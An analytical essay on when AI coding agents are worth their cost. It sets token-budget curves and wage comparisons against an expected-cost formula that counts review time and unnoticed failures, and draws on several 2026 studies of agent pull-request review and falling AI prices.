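An agent fails tasks it could have finished if the evaluator sets the token budget too low, but with a very high budget, some of its successes may cost more than paying a person would. To see both effects, the evaluator can run the same tasks at several budgets and plot the success rate against the average spending per task. The curve usually rises steeply and then flattens. A budget on the flat part is right for measuring what an agent can do. A firm deciding how much to spend should stop earlier, at the point where another dollar no longer saves a dollar of human work.

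*FC-SWE* (2026) has such curves for software agents. It gave three versions of a model up to 11 attempts at each of 500 tasks, and stopped counting the cost of a task after the first success. The table gives the average tokens per task, with the number of attempts allowed in brackets:

| Version of the model | To solve 50% of tasks | To solve 60% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.22 million (5) | 13.57 million (10) |
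| After standard reinforcement learning | 4.39 million (3) | 6.29 million (5) |
| After the paper's own training method | 3.15 million (2) | 5.08 million (4) |

The original model needs about 5.35 million more tokens per task to raise its success rate from 50% to 60%. If each solved task saves $300 of human work, that increase is worth $30 per task, so the extra attempts save money only if a million tokens cost less than about $5.60. For the third version, the limit is about $15.50. Both limits are higher than they would be in practice, because stopping at the first success assumes a perfect checker. The token counts are also partly estimates.

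The horizontal axis should show the budget the evaluator sets, not the number of tokens the agent used in each run. *BeyondSWE* (2026) plots success against tokens used, and its curve rises, then flattens or declines. In many of the long runs, the agent kept exploring and attempting repairs that didn't work. As in SWE-Marathon, part of the decline may come from agents getting stuck on hard tasks.

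An evaluator should run each task more than once at each budget. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) cites evidence that an agent's token use varies widely between runs of the same task, and that models underestimate how many tokens they will use. The evaluator should also keep the instructions the same at every budget, because the results of *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) suggest that careful instructions can substantially reduce token use on some tasks.

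Spending should be measured in dollars, because providers charge different prices for different kinds of token. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a test in which removing 38.4% of the text that tools returned to the agent raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns looking for what was missing. It also cites a 2.5-fold difference between scaffolds in the cost of a merged feature, while Vats and Golev reported a 40-fold difference in tokens.

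Evaluation also costs money. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) separates the evaluation budget, which pays for trial runs, from the deployment budget, which pays for the chosen agent's later work. If a firm spends $5,000 on trials to find an agent that saves $20 more per task, it recovers the money after 250 tasks.

### Comparing the agent with a wage

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a METR chart of time horizon against spending to compare agents with people. He divided the cost of running an agent on a task by the hours a person would need for it, to get an hourly rate he could compare with the $120 an hour for METR's human engineers.

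Ord calls the level of spending at which this hourly rate is lowest an agent's sweet spot. The lowest rate was 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and $40 an hour for o3. Beyond the sweet spot, each increase in task length costs more. Ord puts the start of the plateau, or saturation point, where 10% more spending lengthens the time horizon by only 1%. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at that point. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

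These rates are for attempts, and an agent fails half the tasks at its 50% horizon. At $120 an hour, GPT-5's attempt at a two-hour task costs $240, the same as the engineer, but each success costs about $480. Ord warns that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the figures illustrate the method better than they describe current agents.

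### The expected cost of giving a task to an agent

A firm also has to pay for review and for failures. The expected cost of giving an agent a task is the average cost over many similar tasks:

```
expected cost = R + V + c × H + u × D
```

- *R* is the cost of running the agent.
- *V* is the cost of reviewing its work.
- *c* is the share of runs that fail and that the reviewer catches.
- *H* is the cost of having a person do the task instead.
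- *u* is the share of runs that fail without anyone noticing.
- *D* is the average damage from an unnoticed failure, including the eventual repair.

The dollar amounts in this illustration are invented. A person would charge $300 for the task, which is two and a half hours of work at $120 an hour. The agent costs $30 to run, and an engineer then spends 25 minutes reviewing the result, which costs another $50. The agent succeeds 46% of the time, which is OpenAI's estimate for tasks of two to four hours.

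If the reviewer catches every failure:

1. Running the agent and reviewing its work costs $30 + $50 = $80.
2. A person redoes 54% of the tasks, which costs 0.54 × $300 = $162 on average.
3. The expected cost is $80 + $162 = $242, so the agent saves $58 per task.

If 5% of runs fail unnoticed, at $1,000 each:

1. Running and review still cost $80.
2. The reviewer now catches failures in 49% of runs, and redoing those costs 0.49 × $300 = $147.
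3. The unnoticed failures cost 0.05 × $1,000 = $50.
4. The expected cost is $80 + $147 + $50 = $277, and the saving falls to $23.

Each unnoticed failure costs $1,000, which is $700 more than the $300 cost of redoing the task. The $58 saving therefore disappears when *u* reaches 58 ÷ 700, or about 8.3%, which corresponds to the reviewer missing about 15% of the agent's failures. If *u* is any higher, the agent costs more than the person.

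When the reviewer catches every failure, the agent saves money if its success rate is above (*R* + *V*) ÷ *H*, which is about 27% here, so an agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still be worth using. The calculation is more sensitive to the cost of review. At a 46% success rate, the saving disappears once review costs $108, or 54 minutes of the engineer's time, even if she catches every failure.

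For the comparison to be fair to the agent, the $300 has to include the cost of the person's own mistakes and of reviewing her work. Suppose her work also needs a $50 review and fails unnoticed 2% of the time, costing $1,000 each time. Her total cost is then $370, and the agent remains cheaper until about 14% of its runs fail unnoticed. Reviewers may also reject good work. If they rejected a tenth of the agent's successes, people would redo another 4.6% of the tasks, adding about $14 to the average cost.

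### How long does review take?

Review may already cost more than running the agent. At the company studied by He and colleagues, developers averaged 44.3 pull requests (changes submitted for review) in April 2026, so the $856 works out to about $19 of Claude Code use per pull request. Ten minutes of review by an engineer at $120 an hour would cost more than that.

He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the final decision, and 22% longer in total. These times include waiting, so they don't measure how long anyone spent reading. Even if reading time also rose by 20%, a $50 review would cost $60, which wouldn't change the example's result.

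Other studies find that agents' pull requests are merged faster than people's. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, but stayed below the human median in every month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests were consistently merged faster. Unlike He and colleagues' study, these two don't hold the developer constant, and people may give agents easier changes.

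A fast merge can also mean that nobody read the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though maintainers may have looked at some without leaving a comment. Of the pull requests that did have a review, 59% had reviews only from other agents. Skipping human review reduces *V* but is likely to increase *u*.

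The company in He and colleagues' study reduced human review as its output grew. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers didn't reverse merged changes more often, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But this measure misses undiscovered faults, which matter most in the formula.

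Reviewers also seem to work differently on agents' code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked their review activities by time spent, and writing feedback ranked lower for AI-written changes than for human ones. Neither result gives minutes per review, but a firm can measure that by having its engineers time themselves on a few dozen changes without telling them which ones an agent wrote.

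### Is the work getting cheaper?

Studies of AI prices disagree widely, largely because they measure different things. The last column shows what each rate would do to a $30 run in a year if it applied to software work:

| Study | What it measures | Change in a year | The $30 run after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | List price per token, at the same capability | falls about 40% | $18, if token use stays the same |
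| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of reaching a given benchmark score | falls 5- to 10-fold | $3 to $6 |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score | falls 13-fold | about $2.30 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running the leading models | rises 3- to 18-fold | $90 to $540 |

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the price of a given level of performance falls quickly. A firm that keeps buying last year's performance therefore saves money, but one that always buys the best model may pay more, because each new leading model tends to be larger and to produce more text before answering. The paper's evidence for software is thin, with only 21 prices from SWE-bench Verified.

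Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, used benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. They found that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. A firm should therefore forecast a slower fall in cost for an agent it already uses than for a newly released model.

Zhu (2026) estimates in *The Price of Intelligence* that average prices across the market fell 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% confidence interval 10 to 59%), though the index did not fall in the last seven months. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, which is closer to what a firm pays for, but could not tell whether it rose or fell. This is mainly because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier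 month. The November revision withdraws the first version's per-task result. The revision does not contradict the 13-fold estimate, because its per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models that supplied that estimate's cheapest prices.

We therefore have good evidence that a fixed benchmark score is getting cheaper to reach, but no reliable trend for the price of finished software work. The dispute makes little difference to the example, because even free tokens would reduce the expected cost with 5% unnoticed failures only from $277 to $247. If the firm switched to a leading model at $90 per run, the success rate would have to rise by 20 points to offset the extra $60, assuming the same share of unnoticed failures.

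### Which work can tolerate failures?

The damage from an unnoticed failure largely determines how reliable an agent has to be. The second column of this table uses the example's 46% success rate and $50 review. In the third, nobody reviews the work, so every failure goes unnoticed:

| Damage from an unnoticed failure | With review: most runs that can fail unnoticed | Without review: success rate needed |
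|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 8.3% | 73% |
| $10,000 | 0.6% | 97.3% |
| $100,000 | 0.06% | 99.73% |

An agent with a modest success rate suits work that takes a person hours but that an engineer can check in minutes, before it affects anyone. Finding the cause of a crash is a good example if the engineer can reproduce the crash and confirm the explanation. Other examples are building prototypes, speeding up a program that has thorough tests, and translating code that can be run against the original's tests. In each case, a failed attempt mostly wastes the money spent on the run and the time spent on a short review.

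Near-perfect reliability is necessary when a mistake is expensive, hard to reverse or hard to see. Examples include deleting or moving customer data, changing who has access to a system, handling payments and repairing a live service without supervision. It is also necessary for work that takes as long to check as to do, even if mistakes are cheap, because reviewing the work would take all the time the agent saved. Testing can rarely establish that an agent is reliable enough for the most dangerous jobs. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.06% of runs fail unnoticed, an evaluator would need about 5,000 independent runs with no such failures.

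For the same kind of work, the harm from a failure can depend on how the agent is used. In monitoring training runs, where OpenAI's agents do best, an agent that watches alongside the existing alarms does no extra harm when it misses a problem. But if it replaces the engineer who was watching, a missed problem could waste days of computing.

A firm can also make some dangerous work safer to delegate by limiting the damage a failure can do. If it releases an agent's change to 1% of customers first and notices the fault there, a $100,000 failure might cost only about $1,000. Backups and restricted permissions can also limit the damage, but only if somebody tests the backups and sets the permissions before the agent starts.
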